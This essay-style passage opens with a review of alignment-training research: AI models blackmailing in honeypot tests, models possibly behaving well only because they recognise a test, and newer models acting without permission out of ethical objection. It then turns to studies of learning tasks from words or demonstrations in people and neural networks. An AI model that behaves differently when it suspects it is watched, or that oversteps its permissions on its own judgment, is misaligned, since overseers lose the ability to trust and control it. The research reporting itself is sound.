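A model can pass a honeypot because it wouldn't blackmail anyone, or because it recognises that it is being tested. One critic of the work on Claude suggested that the advice data may have made the model more likely to recognise the test. A model that used to treat the scenario as a ridiculous role-play might now see it as an alignment test and behave well for that reason. Advice about ethical dilemmas could well teach a model to notice when a situation contains one.

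The simplest version of this worry is that the model had read about the tests. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. But these models could still have recognised the type of situation.

Their main evidence that the training had a broader effect comes from an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour, which they did not train on. Training on scenarios like the honeypots lowered misconduct on the honeypots but not on this assessment. The model trained on 3 million tokens of difficult advice had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on about 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

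This is good evidence that the advice data taught something more general than how to pass three tests. It is weaker evidence for the value of reasons, because the 85-million-token set also contained ethical reasoning. The two sets differed in the kind of situation they covered. The evidence also does not fully answer the critic, because a model that had become good at recognising tests in general would also do well on this assessment.

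Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training. The two models differ in other ways, so the training data may not be the only cause. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the original test. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, that score is weak evidence of how well the training generalised, because both were trained on very similar scenarios.

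The Google DeepMind team's results partly support this approach. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on its own version of the advice data and tested it in four settings unlike the training conversations. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm a delusion, and in another, it faced a threat to its autonomy while handling emails. The advice data helped in all four settings, and midtraining on documents helped in most. The team thought that critiquing and rewriting the answers was the most important step, as it was for Claude, but it didn't run full ablations, so its results support the recipe as a whole more than they support teaching reasons in particular.

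The team also found that a model can easily overgeneralise from good examples. When it trained Gemini on conversations in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification, the model started asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?".

The least encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), which compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose to behave well, another on documents in which they choose to behave badly, and the third on neither. Both sets of documents gave the AIs' reasons for their choices. All three copies then had further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

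The copy that had read about good AIs did best on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On realistic agent tasks, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. Both sets of documents improved behaviour on a blackmail test, although the good examples helped more. If models simply adopt the reasons they read, it is hard to explain why even stories about badly behaved AIs reduced blackmail. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, and warns that such training might make models better at noticing tests instead of better behaved.

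OpenAI's result doesn't directly contradict the others. OpenAI used documents that described AIs in general, not the intended character of the model being trained, and didn't follow them with training on good conduct. Li and colleagues also found that documents did much less without demonstrations. But Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail by more than two thirds using only documents, stories and general chat training, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain the different results.

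In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested current models in new scenarios. They wrote simulations of situations in which a model might do harm, ran the models through them with an automated auditing tool, and reviewed the transcripts by hand. They found four kinds of failure, some of which appeared in newer Claude models despite the progress on the original blackmail tests. These failures are evidence against the idea that the models behave well whenever they might be in a test, though the researchers can't rule out subtler forms of test awareness. They also show that the good behaviour doesn't extend to every new situation. In some cases, models acted without permission because they objected to a task on ethical grounds, so having an ethical reason didn't prevent misconduct.

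## People taught new tasks by words or by demonstration

Words can tell a learner what to do, as well as explain why an answer or an action is right. People are very good at following such instructions. Someone who hears "press the button when two pictures in a row match" can usually do it at once. A macaque monkey needs weeks or months of training to learn a simple task of this kind, as Cole, Laurent and Stocco point out in *Rapid instructed task learning* (2012), the review that named the human ability to learn tasks quickly from instructions.

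The comparison is a little unfair because the person has already spent years learning a language, while the monkey has to discover that there is a task at all. The gap is much smaller once macaques know what kind of game they are playing. Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, studied well-trained monkeys in a sorting game whose rule kept changing. Using only feedback, the monkeys were about three times slower than people at working out each new rule.

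Some animals can also follow instructions. Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, carried out 74% of spoken requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles", about as well as a child of two and a half. Dogs respond well to human signals, but *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) argues that they lack the human ability to combine familiar words into a wide range of new tasks.

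### From a rule to a key press

A task is only new once, so researchers who study first attempts give each person dozens of tiny tasks with different symbols. Pereg and Meiran (2019), in *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions)*, used a standard procedure with three steps:

1. The screen shows two rules, such as "press left for Y" and "press right for X", and the person studies them until ready.
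2. Up to five of these letters appear in red. The person ignores the rules and presses the same key each time, for example the right one, to move on.
3. Two letters appear in green, and the person now has to follow the rules.

An instructed rule apparently starts to affect how people respond before they have used it. People tend to press the right key more slowly for a red Y than for a red X, although they have never pressed left for Y and don't have to now. The delay was only about 30 milliseconds in the first of three experiments, where it could have been due to chance, but it was clearer in the other two.

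New rules also take up *working memory*, the limited store for information a person is currently using. In the third experiment, people took 565 milliseconds to respond to the first green symbol when they had two new rules to remember, and 999 milliseconds when they had six. The four extra rules barely slowed another group, who needed almost no learning for them because the symbols hinted at the response (a long bar stood for the space bar). This group took 610 milliseconds with two rules and 620 with six.

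People seem to talk themselves through instructions, even instructions without words. In *Articulatory suppression during instruction encoding impedes performance in choice reaction time tasks*, van 't Wout and Jarrold (2022) tested this by showing participants six pictures arranged in the order of their matching keys. While studying the screen, participants repeated "tick, tick, tick", which makes it hard to use inner speech, tapped a foot, or did nothing else. They then did the task without distraction.

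People who had been saying "tick" made errors on 14.0% of trials, compared with 7.8% after foot tapping and 5.8% after undisturbed study. In a second experiment, saying "tick" led to 10.7 percentage points more errors than tapping when people had ten seconds to study, but only 3.7 points more when they had a minute. Van 't Wout and Jarrold suggest that people name the pictures because six rules would fit in memory for words, which holds about seven items, but not in memory for images, which holds only three or four.

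According to the usual account, described by Baumann and Ruge in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules* (2025), people first take in a rule as a statement and then convert it into a form they can act on, probably by imagining or silently rehearsing the movement. Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge (2024), in *Initial learning in the brain*, found signs of this conversion in brain scans of 80 people. Participants watched pictures appear with the correct button marked, but did not press anything. The researchers could still identify which rule participants were looking at from activity in the brain areas that control movement. In other rounds, participants found the rules by trial and error. With both methods, the activity for each rule was consistent between learning and later use in most of the regions studied.

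The conversion can also fail. Cole and colleagues describe patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobes who seemed to understand and remember an instruction but could not carry it out. The early Gemini models that could list their values without reliably showing them had a similar problem. (Researchers have since built a network that performs laboratory tasks from written instructions.)

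### When the teacher can't see the colours

In the card game from the first section, the sentence "moon cards go left" replaced several labelled cards, assuming that the teacher and the learner could both see the moons.

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) tested what happens when they can't. In their online game, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The screen held four clusters of five objects, and the learner had time to visit only one. Circles added points, squares subtracted them, and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points were added or subtracted, and the most valuable objects were pink circles for half of the learners and yellow circles for the other half. The learners had to discover these rules over ten rounds.

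Most learners had a teacher who saw what every object was worth and watched the learner play. After each round, *chat* teachers sent written messages that the learner couldn't reply to. *Demonstration* teachers played the same round themselves while the learner watched. Teachers with *full visibility* also saw the learner's screen, with its colours and shapes, while those with *partial visibility* saw only where the objects were and what they were worth.

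The table shows the learners' average total scores, from 164 pairs. The highest possible score was 186.

| Teaching | Full visibility | Partial visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone, with no teacher, also averaged 59. Messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes were therefore worth nothing on average. (Players who could see the value of each object averaged 168.)

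Demonstration teachers didn't need to know what the learner saw. Most of them played as well as they could in both conditions. When a teacher whose screen didn't show colour or shape collected an object worth nine points, the learner still saw the robot pick up a pink circle.

Chat teachers had to put those features into words. With full visibility, they wrote messages like "pink is high positive", which would still be true in the next round. With partial visibility, they wrote "top left corner is the best" or "first one was -7", which applied only to the round that had just ended. To learn anything general from such a message, the learner had to remember which object it referred to and work out what had made that object good or bad. In effect, these teachers could no longer describe the task and gave a few labelled examples instead.

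Words did have one advantage when both players saw the same things. Sumers and colleagues used the learners' last three rounds to estimate what the learners had come to value. Only learners with a full-visibility chat teacher gave enough weight to the combination of pink and circle. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended more to collect circles of any colour. That was reasonable, because a teacher who wants a high score takes every circle in a cluster, and the learner can't easily tell that two were worth eight points each and the third only two.

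Precision also had a drawback, in that many chat teachers told the learner about the best objects immediately but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. This may be why the two kinds of teaching produced nearly equal scores under full visibility.

The partial-visibility condition is an extreme case, and the ban on replies made it more so. In an ordinary conversation, the learner could have said "the first one was a yellow square", and the teacher could have started to work out the rule. The experiment shows how much teaching by words depends on a shared view of the task, but it probably exaggerates how often people fail because they lack one.

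### Codes invented from scratch

People who play such a game already know a language with words for colours and shapes, and teaching them in words might work well only for that reason. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed this advantage by using neural networks that had to develop their own code.

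In their game, each colour is worth between −6 and 6 points and each shape between −3 and 3, and an object's value is the sum of the two. The student network receives three objects and must choose the most valuable. The teacher network receives the values but not the student's three objects, so its teaching has to work for any three. A language teacher sends up to ten initially meaningless symbols from a vocabulary of 80. A demonstration teacher selects two examples, each showing three objects and the teacher's choice among them. The two networks train together for 128,000 games. Yu and colleagues then tested them on value assignments not used in training.

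To make the game harder, the researchers increased the number of colours and shapes. The quantities below follow from their description of the game.

| Colours and shapes | Features | Different objects | Possible sets of three | Ways to assign the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 6 | 9 | 84 | 36 |
| 4 of each | 8 | 16 | 560 | 576 |
| 5 of each | 10 | 25 | 2,300 | 14,400 |
| 6 of each | 12 | 36 | 7,140 | 518,400 |

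With three colours and three shapes, students taught by demonstration did better on new assignments, but with four or more of each, students taught by language did better. The language group's scores were about the same with four and five of each and slightly lower with six, while the demonstration group's scores kept falling.

The table suggests why the order reverses. Two demonstrations can include at most six different objects, which is two thirds of the objects in the easiest game but only a sixth in the hardest. A message can describe features instead. For example, "red is good" covers every red object at once, and from the easiest game to the hardest, the number of features only doubles while the number of objects quadruples.

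In the easiest game, language generalised poorly for a different reason. There are only 36 ways to assign the values, and the networks trained on about 29 of them. They could do well in training by learning a separate message for each assignment, but those messages don't help with the other seven. The two kinds of teaching did about equally well on the training assignments, so the language networks had learned a code that worked but didn't generalise. With hundreds of assignments, memorising becomes harder and a code that describes features becomes more useful. A demonstration needs less of a code because it consists of the same kind of objects that the student has to choose between.

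Language also worked better than demonstration when the teacher had little training. When Yu and colleagues trained the networks on only 5% of the assignments, students taught by demonstration scored no better than chance, while those taught by language still scored well above it. In one of these runs, the teacher used only two different messages for all the assignments it was given. Two messages can't specify exact values for so many assignments, so each must have conveyed something rough, such as which features tended to be good.

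The exact point where language overtakes demonstration means little, because it depends on the limit of ten symbols or two examples. Yu and colleagues report the same general pattern with other limits.

### Harder rules for people

In a later paper with almost the same title, *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people played a version of the robot game in which each object was worth plus or minus one point. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, making eight kinds. After ten rounds, the learners had to say which kinds were good. In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, teachers could see everything the learner saw.

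The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as "blue objects are good". A harder rule was that solid pink and hollow blue objects are good. Under this rule, half of the pink objects and half of the solid ones are good, so neither colour nor fill alone predicts whether an object is good. A teacher can still state the rule in one short sentence. Learners who only watched demonstrations had to notice the combination themselves, and they tended to settle on a rule that was too simple.

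Learners did better overall when their teachers used words, and the advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. This agrees with the simulation's results on hard tasks. On easy tasks, the networks had learned better from demonstrations, but people did not. This is consistent with the prediction by Yu and colleagues, who expected demonstrations to work better on easy tasks only when teachers and learners had no shared language.

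A second experiment, with 284 pairs, repeated the 2020 test by hiding the features from some teachers. This again made teaching by words much less effective but did not affect teaching by demonstration. With the harder rule, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy, while their learners found it difficult. When the teaching was in words, teachers and learners agreed about the difficulty. A teacher can demonstrate the game just by playing it, leaving the learner to work out the rule, but must work out the rule first to describe it well.

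All of these games involve rules for sorting objects. Sumers and colleagues note that teachers of music, dance, cooking and surgery rely heavily on demonstration, even though their fields have large vocabularies. Demonstration also helps when the learner only has to remember a series of actions with objects. In *Exploring the effects of demonstration and enactment in facilitating recall of instructions*, people correctly recalled 62% of the action-object pairs after a demonstration and 48% after spoken instructions. *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents* reports the same advantage in several earlier studies, even when the demonstration was a silent video. In these tasks, the learner has no hidden rule to infer, because the demonstration shows exactly which actions to repeat.

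Outside the laboratory, people can usually learn from both words and experience. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people learned video games by playing them, and some first received written advice from earlier players, such as a warning about what makes you lose. The advice reduced the median number of attempts they needed from 4 to 2.25. Sumers and colleagues suggest teaching in the opposite order, using demonstrations first to show the general behaviour and then words to correct the details.

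## A network that performs unseen laboratory tasks from written instructions

A neural network can also follow instructions for a task it has never performed. The best network in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* (Riveland and Pouget, 2024) averaged 83% correct on such tasks from written instructions alone. The researchers wanted to model how a brain might turn words into action, so they kept the part that processes the instructions separate from the part that performs the task.

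### From a sentence to a direction

A language model pretrained on ordinary text turns each word of the instruction into a list of numbers. The network averages these lists, and one layer of trainable weights compresses the average into 64 numbers, the instruction vector e.

The acting part is a *recurrent* network, which means that its 256 units receive their own previous activity as input at every time step. A trial lasts 150 steps. At step t, the network computes its activity h from the sensory input x, the instruction vector and its last activity, and then computes a response y:

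hₜ = f(xₜ, e, hₜ₋₁)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

The sensory input represents two senses, each with a ring of 32 units that prefer different directions. A stimulus at 90° produces a hill of activity around the 90° unit, and a stronger stimulus produces a higher hill. A separate signal means the network should wait. The network responds with a similar hill of activity on a ring of 32 output units. The response counts as correct only if the network waits for the signal to end and then points within 18° of the right direction. If the task calls for no response, the network must do nothing.

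Riveland and Pouget wrote 50 tasks of this kind in five families. Four of them appear below, with the correct answers for a trial in which the first sense receives a strong stimulus at 90° and a weak one at 150°, while the second sense receives the reverse. ("DM" stands for decision-making and "Mod" for modality, or sense.)

| Task | Sense that counts | Respond to | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
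| DMMod1 | first | the stronger stimulus | 90° |
| AntiDMMod1 | first | the weaker stimulus | 150° |
| DMMod2 | second | the stronger stimulus | 150° |
| AntiDMMod2 | second | the weaker stimulus | 90° |

A network that has practised the other three tasks can already attend to the first sense and choose the weaker stimulus. AntiDMMod1 requires only these two skills, but the network has never used them together. Another task, COMP1, presents two stimuli one after the other. The network must point to the first if it was stronger, and otherwise do nothing. Like the tasks above, COMP1 requires comparing strengths, but the network must also remember the first stimulus and sometimes withhold a response.

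The acting network learned from the correct responses over at least 5.4 million trials, while the language model's weights stayed fixed. Each task had 20 differently worded instructions, and the researchers used 15 of them in training. The best network was 97% correct on the remaining five, so it had not simply memorised the sentences.

### Tasks left out of training

In the main test, which was harder, Riveland and Pouget trained networks on 45 tasks and then gave them the other five with only instructions. They compared several language models and three controls. One control received only a record of which of the instruction set's 181 words appeared in the sentence, without their order. The other two received no language. One had an arbitrary code for each task, and the other had a code that the researchers built by hand from ten features, such as "weaker instead of stronger".

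| Source of the task information | Approximate number of weights | Correct on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code | – | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 57% |
| List of words, no order | – | 64% |
| BERT | 100 million | 66% |
| CLIP | 60 million | 68% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 68% |
| SBERT | 100 million | 79% |
| SBERT, large | 300 million | 83% |
| Hand-built code | – | 88% |

The network with arbitrary codes can't infer a new task from its code. It still scored 39% because the tasks share requirements, such as waiting for the signal, so its score is the right baseline for the other networks. The hand-built code shows roughly how well a network can do when its input specifies exactly how the tasks are related. Large SBERT came within five points of that score, and training its last layers on the tasks brought it within two.

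To check that the networks were using the instructions, Riveland and Pouget gave them stimuli from one unseen task and the instruction for another. Accuracy fell most for the networks that had done best.

### Which knowledge of language helps

SBERT is BERT with further training to represent whole sentences, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The two models are the same size, so the 13-point gap between them is the clearest evidence for Riveland and Pouget's conclusion that knowledge of whole-sentence meaning is what helps. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, and the network using it did worse than the one given an unordered list of words. Such a list at least shows whether an instruction contains "stronger" or "weaker".

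Riveland and Pouget also argue that size isn't the deciding factor, since GPT-2 XL is five times as large as the best model and scored 15 points lower. But size did help within each type of model, adding 11 points for GPT-2 and four for SBERT. The smaller GPT-2 started at a disadvantage, because its network never mastered all the training tasks and the researchers had to accept a lower standard for it.

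The result for GPT-2 may not apply to next-word prediction in general. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to follow 108 short instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", by copying a program's actions. The agent started with no knowledge of language, so its representations of the instructions came entirely from learning to act on them. These representations were organised much like those of newer next-word models, including Llama and Qwen, with similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match with BERT and CLIP was clearly weaker. Milano and Nolfi measured similarity rather than success on new tasks, so a network built on Llama might still do worse than one built on SBERT. But their results make it hard to argue that next-word prediction leaves a model without the kind of knowledge that action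 requires.

Some previous training on language seems necessary. Riveland and Pouget also tried reading networks that had to learn the meaning of sentences from the 50 tasks alone, and these generalised poorly.

Every network also did worse on the thirty tasks that need an instruction with an "if" in it, such as COMP1. Performance dropped more for most of the networks that read instructions than for the one with hand-built codes, which performed the same tasks without reading sentences, so part of the difficulty came from the grammar of the instructions.

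### Tasks arranged like their instructions

Riveland and Pouget's explanation is geometrical. The activity of 256 units at one moment can be treated as a point in a space with 256 dimensions. Switching from DMMod2 to AntiDMMod2 moves this point in some direction. If the step from "stronger" to "weaker" has the same direction whichever sense counts, then

AntiDMMod1 ≈ DMMod1 + (AntiDMMod2 − DMMod2)

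The four tasks form the corners of a parallelogram, so the three practised tasks determine where the fourth lies. Their instructions can have the same arrangement, because they also differ in whether they contain "stronger" or "weaker" and in which sense they mention. If a language model places the new instruction at the fourth corner of its own parallelogram, it will direct the acting network to roughly the right position for the new task.

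When the researchers left AntiDMMod1 out of training and plotted the activity, they found this arrangement in the network with large SBERT, which got 82% of the trials right. The network with GPT-2 XL showed no consistent step from "stronger" to "weaker" and got 6% right, about what one would expect if it usually pointed to the stronger stimulus.

According to the paper's description of the trials, though, the direction that was stronger in one sense was always weaker in the other, as in the table of four tasks above. If so, AntiDMMod1 and DMMod2 always have the same correct answer, and a network could succeed at the new task by performing the old one. The two tasks occupy different places in the plots, which suggests that the network didn't do this, but the 82% alone doesn't rule it out.

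More general evidence covers all the tasks. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell DMMod2 from AntiDMMod2 by the network's activity, then tested it on DMMod1 and AntiDMMod1. The classifier could succeed only if the difference in activity between the two tasks was similar in both pairs. They repeated this for eight such contrasts. The better the classifier did with an unseen task, the better the network tended to perform that task (correlation 0.61). Giving the network the wrong instruction also lowered the classifier's scores.

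Riveland and Pouget tested more directly whether the arrangement causes the success, which a correlation can't show. They combined the vectors of three practised tasks using the formula above and gave the network the result in place of an instruction. This raised the performance of the network with arbitrary codes from 39% to 60%, and the networks trained with language did far better. So the acting network can use such combinations to perform a task it hasn't practised, and training with instructions makes them more usable.

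In SBERT, the arrangement appears gradually in the middle layers, which had never been trained on the tasks. In the other language models, it is weak until the final layer of 64 numbers. That layer was trained on only 45 tasks, so it is poorly suited to inferring how a new task relates to them. Making the layer more powerful lowered accuracy, probably because it then fitted the training tasks too closely.

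The instruction also changes how single units respond. One unit responded most to one direction when the task was to point at a stimulus, and to the opposite direction when the task was to point away from it, although the network had never practised pointing away. Another unit gradually added up the evidence for one stimulus over the other, and reversed the sign when the instruction asked for the weaker stimulus.

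Brains show signs of something similar. The review *Cognitive Control* describes a study in which a classifier learned to recognise the components of familiar tasks from scans of people's frontal lobes, and could then recognise them in new tasks. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) also reports such reusable representations in people. Courellis (2025), in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients and concluded that the frontal cortex's representations of tasks inherit the structure of language.

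Such an arrangement can also arise without language. The review describes macaques that learned three tasks with shared parts, and their brains represented those parts similarly across tasks. *The shape of our thoughts* describes another study of patients, in which neurons in the hippocampus came to represent a task abstractly whether the patients had learned it by experience or from verbal instructions. Language may add a quick way to reach the right point in an arrangement that practice has already built.

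### Passing a task on in words

People can also describe a task once they have worked it out. To model this, Riveland and Pouget added a third network that takes the acting network's activity and writes an instruction, one word at a time. They trained it to reproduce the instruction that had caused the activity.

They then tested whether the system could put a task into words without having been told what it was:

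1. The researchers withheld the instruction and froze all the weights.
2. They showed the network trials of the task together with the correct responses, and adjusted only the 64 numbers of the instruction vector until the network performed well, usually at 90% correct.
3. The writing network turned the resulting activity into a sentence.
4. A partner network, trained separately, received the sentence and attempted the task.

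The second step, learning from demonstrations, used 51,200 trials for one round of adjustment, whereas the partner needed a single sentence. The method wasn't designed to minimise trials, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many examples a sentence can replace in general. The search also tended to get stuck on vectors for related tasks.

The table shows how often the partner was correct. In the second row, the first network had never practised the task, but its writing component had seen instructions for it. In the third row, the task was new to both.

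| The network that wrote the instruction | Partner had practised the task | Task was new to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Had practised the task | 93% | 78% |
| Had only seen instructions for it | 82% | 73% |
| Had neither practised nor described it | 71% | 63% |

The bottom right figure is the most surprising because neither network had performed the task before, yet the sentence still raised the partner's score well above the 39% of a network with no useful information. In the first row, 53% of the writing component's instructions had wording that wasn't in its training sentences. These worked nearly as well as the rest, and partners that had practised the task got 88% correct with them.

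Copying the 64 numbers directly into the partner gave only 31% correct, even when both networks had practised every task, because each network had learned its own code. Riveland and Pouget conclude that independent networks need a medium they can all interpret, and that language is one. But the researchers had supplied this shared medium by giving both networks the same language model and set of instructions. A learned translation between the two codes might have worked as well.

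In a University of Geneva press release, Pouget said that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first time two AIs had talked to each other in a purely linguistic way. "Talked" overstates it, since one network sends a single sentence and the other can't reply. The networks of Yu and colleagues in the previous section also taught each other tasks with symbols, but they used their own code, while these networks use English.

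### New combinations of old skills

The most important limit is that every unseen task was a new combination of skills the network had already practised, such as attending to one sense, choosing the weaker stimulus or withholding a response. The hand-built codes show this, since they needed only ten features to specify all 50 tasks. The instructions for the unseen tasks also consisted of familiar parts. No instruction could have made this network trace a circle or respond to the second-strongest of five stimuli.

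Leaving out only five of the 50 tasks also means that close relatives of each one usually remain in training. In a stricter test, Riveland and Pouget left out four to six tasks from the same family. Performance then fell to just over 70% with both versions of SBERT and to 72% with hand-built codes. The hand-built codes gave the network perfect information about the tasks but no longer gave it an advantage, so the remaining errors probably came more from a lack of practice at the relevant skills than from misunderstanding the instructions. Even this test often left related tasks in training, because four of the five families contain ten or twelve tasks.

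The amount and variety of practice may be essential. This network trained on millions of trials across 45 overlapping tasks. For a different network trained on only a few tasks, language alone was not enough.

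## Adapting a known task by language alone or by a learned transformation

Someone who has only ever tried to win at poker can start playing to lose as soon as a friend suggests it. They still use what they know about the rules and the strength of each hand, but reverse how they bet. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, tried to give a neural network the same ability. Networks at the time often failed after even small changes to a task.

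Losing on purpose is a demanding test because a network that ignores the new goal does worse than one that bets at random. Lampinen (2020), in *A Computational Framework for Learning and Transforming Task Representations*, notes that critics had already cited this kind of reversal as a challenge for deep learning.

One way to put the new task into words is to describe the losing game in full, like any other game. The other is to state only the change, "now try to lose", and leave the learner to apply it to the poker it already knows. Lampinen and McClelland trained networks to use each kind of description, and stating only the change worked far better in their hardest tests. They call such a change a *meta-mapping*, a function that takes the representation of one task and returns the representation of another.

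### From poker to losing poker

The network makes this change in five steps. (The formulas leave out the parts that turn cards or images into numbers and turn the results back into actions.)

1. **Represent the task.** An example network E reads hands from the game, with the bets made and the rewards they earned, and condenses them into a list of 512 numbers, z. It processes each example separately and then keeps the largest value in each position, so their order doesn't matter. Alternatively, a language network L produces z from a description.

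   z(poker) = E(example₁, example₂, …) or z(poker) = L("play poker")

2. **Set the weights.** A *hypernetwork* H, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns z into weights for the task network T. With these weights, T estimates the reward for each possible bet on a hand.

   expected rewards = T(hand; H(z(poker)))

3. **Represent the change.** E reads pairs of tasks instead of hands of cards, or L reads a short instruction.

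   m = E((z(hearts), z(losing hearts)), (z(rummy), z(losing rummy)), …) or m = L("switch to losing")

4. **Transform the task.** H turns m into a different set of weights for T, which now takes a task as its input.

   z(losing poker) = T(z(poker); H(m))

5. **Play.** The network repeats step 2 with the new representation.

   expected rewards = T(hand; H(z(losing poker)))

Nothing in steps 3 to 5 requires any experience of losing at poker. The network does need experience of losing at other games, because that is how it learns the transformation. Suppose it is learning to win and to lose at hearts, rummy and blackjack. It builds m from hearts and rummy and applies it to ordinary blackjack. Training then reduces the squared distance between the result and the network's own representation of losing blackjack:

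loss = ‖T(z(blackjack); H(m)) − z(losing blackjack)‖²

In later rounds the games change roles, so the network can't simply memorise one answer.

### Why adding a vector is not enough

The network in the previous section could perform some new tasks by adding a fixed vector to the representation of a familiar one. Lampinen and McClelland prove that this can't work for every change of task.

Their proof uses tasks that consist of computing a function. Suppose that adding a vector a to any task's representation means "add 1 to the result", and adding b means "multiply the result by 2". Starting from the function x, the network could add 1 and then double, which should give 2x + 2. Or it could double and then add 1, which should give 2x + 1. But the order of addition makes no difference to vectors:

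z(x) + a + b = z(x) + b + a

The two functions would need the same representation, although they give different answers. Reversing a goal raises a similar problem, because reversing it twice should restore the original task, whereas adding the same vector twice only moves the representation further away (unless the vector is zero and does nothing). A task network can avoid both problems because it can also rotate, stretch or flip the space of representations.

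Lampinen and McClelland first tested the method on polynomials with four variables. The transformations included multiplying by 3, squaring, and swapping variables. They scored the network so that perfect predictions earned 100% and always answering zero earned 0%. When it transformed a known polynomial into one it had never computed, it scored 89% with transformations it had trained on and 86% with 16 unfamiliar ones, which it had to infer from example pairs. Using the old representation unchanged scored only 4% and 19%, respectively.

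The network uses the same E, H and T for tasks and for transformations of tasks. The researchers call this design *homoiconic*, a term for programming languages that can handle programs as data. When they used separate copies of E and H for tasks and transformations, the scores on polynomials fell to 83% and 81%, which suggests that training on one helps with the other.

### Red and blue change places

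A harder test used two simple games in a room of six by six squares. In the pick-up game, the agent collects an object by moving onto its square, and in the push-off game, it pushes objects over the edge. It earns 1 point for each good object and loses 1 for each bad one. The room contains eight objects in two colours, and an episode ends after the agent has collected or pushed off four of them or made 150 moves.

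The ten colours always appear in the same five pairs, and either colour in a pair can be the good one. Across two games, this gives 20 tasks. Lampinen and McClelland trained networks on 18 of them and held out the two in which blue is good and red is bad, so during training red objects always earned a point and blue ones always lost one.

Four descriptions of the pick-up game illustrate what the network had to work out:

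| Description | Good colour | Used in training |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up, green, yellow, first | green | yes |
| pick-up, green, yellow, second | yellow | yes |
| pick-up, red, blue, first | red | yes |
| pick-up, red, blue, second | blue | no |

One kind of network had to perform the task using only the new description in the last row. Another received the familiar description in the third row and the instruction "switch colors", which it had practised with the other four pairs. A third learned both the tasks and the transformation from examples. None of them had practised collecting blue objects and avoiding red ones.

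The scores are percentages of the best possible reward, averaged over the runs (five per version), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Pick-up | Push-off |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation, from examples | 88.0% (75.0 to 99.0) | 71.7% (42.0 to 94.6) |
| Transformation, from words | 69.2% (49.5 to 84.5) | 74.9% (60.9 to 85.5) |
| New description alone | −92.8% (−96.3 to −88.4) | −79.7% (−92.8 to −59.1) |

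An agent that collected only bad objects would score −100%, and one that ignored colour, for example by moving at random, would score about zero. A score of −92.8% therefore means that the agent played the pick-up game skilfully but nearly always chose red objects, as it had throughout training.

The intervals for the two kinds of transformation are wide and overlap, so we can't tell from this experiment whether examples or words worked better. But they are far from the intervals for the description alone, so the main result doesn't depend on a lucky run.

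The failure makes sense given the training data, in which "red, blue" always came with "first". The network could get every red-and-blue training task right while using the last word only for the other pairs. Nothing in the 18 tasks required "second" to mean the same thing for every pair, though a person would assume it does.

Early in training, the language-only network scored slightly above zero on the two held-out tasks, but its score on them fell as it got better at the others. The network may first have learned a rough general use of "second" and later made an exception for red and blue, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

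The comparison favours the transformation in one respect, because the networks that used it had extra training that paired each task with its reverse, while the language-only network had to discover from the descriptions that such pairs existed. This extra training might simply have made the networks better at using descriptions, so Lampinen and McClelland gave networks trained on transformations the full new descriptions, without applying the transformation. These networks scored −79.6% and −61.0%, so performing the transformation at test time was essential. The check is weaker than it looks, though, because limited computer memory meant that training on transformations couldn't alter how the network built its representations of tasks, and so had little chance to improve them.

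How the researchers chose when to test the networks may also have helped. For each held-out task, they tested the network at the point in training when it did best on the *other* held-out task. They argue that this is unbiased because a task's own score never affects when it is tested. But both tasks reverse red and blue, so a good point for one is likely to be a good point for the other. Without any data on the reversal, the researchers could not have chosen the point this way.

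In another experiment, agents practised reversing good and bad colours but never good and bad shapes. T-shaped objects were always good in training and triangles always bad, and the test reversed them. Agents that transformed a known task scored 64% when they worked from examples and 68% when they worked from words, so they had learned something more general than a set of colour swaps. The language-only agents scored 18%, which was not reliably better than chance. They still did much less badly than before, perhaps because they had 24 training tasks instead of 18.

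### Networks and people try to lose at cards

The card game comes closest to the original poker example. Each player has two cards, each red or black and numbered from 1 to 4. Adjacent numbers in the same colour beat adjacent numbers in different colours, which beat everything else. The player sees only their own hand and bets nothing, a small amount or a larger amount on beating the opponent's hand.

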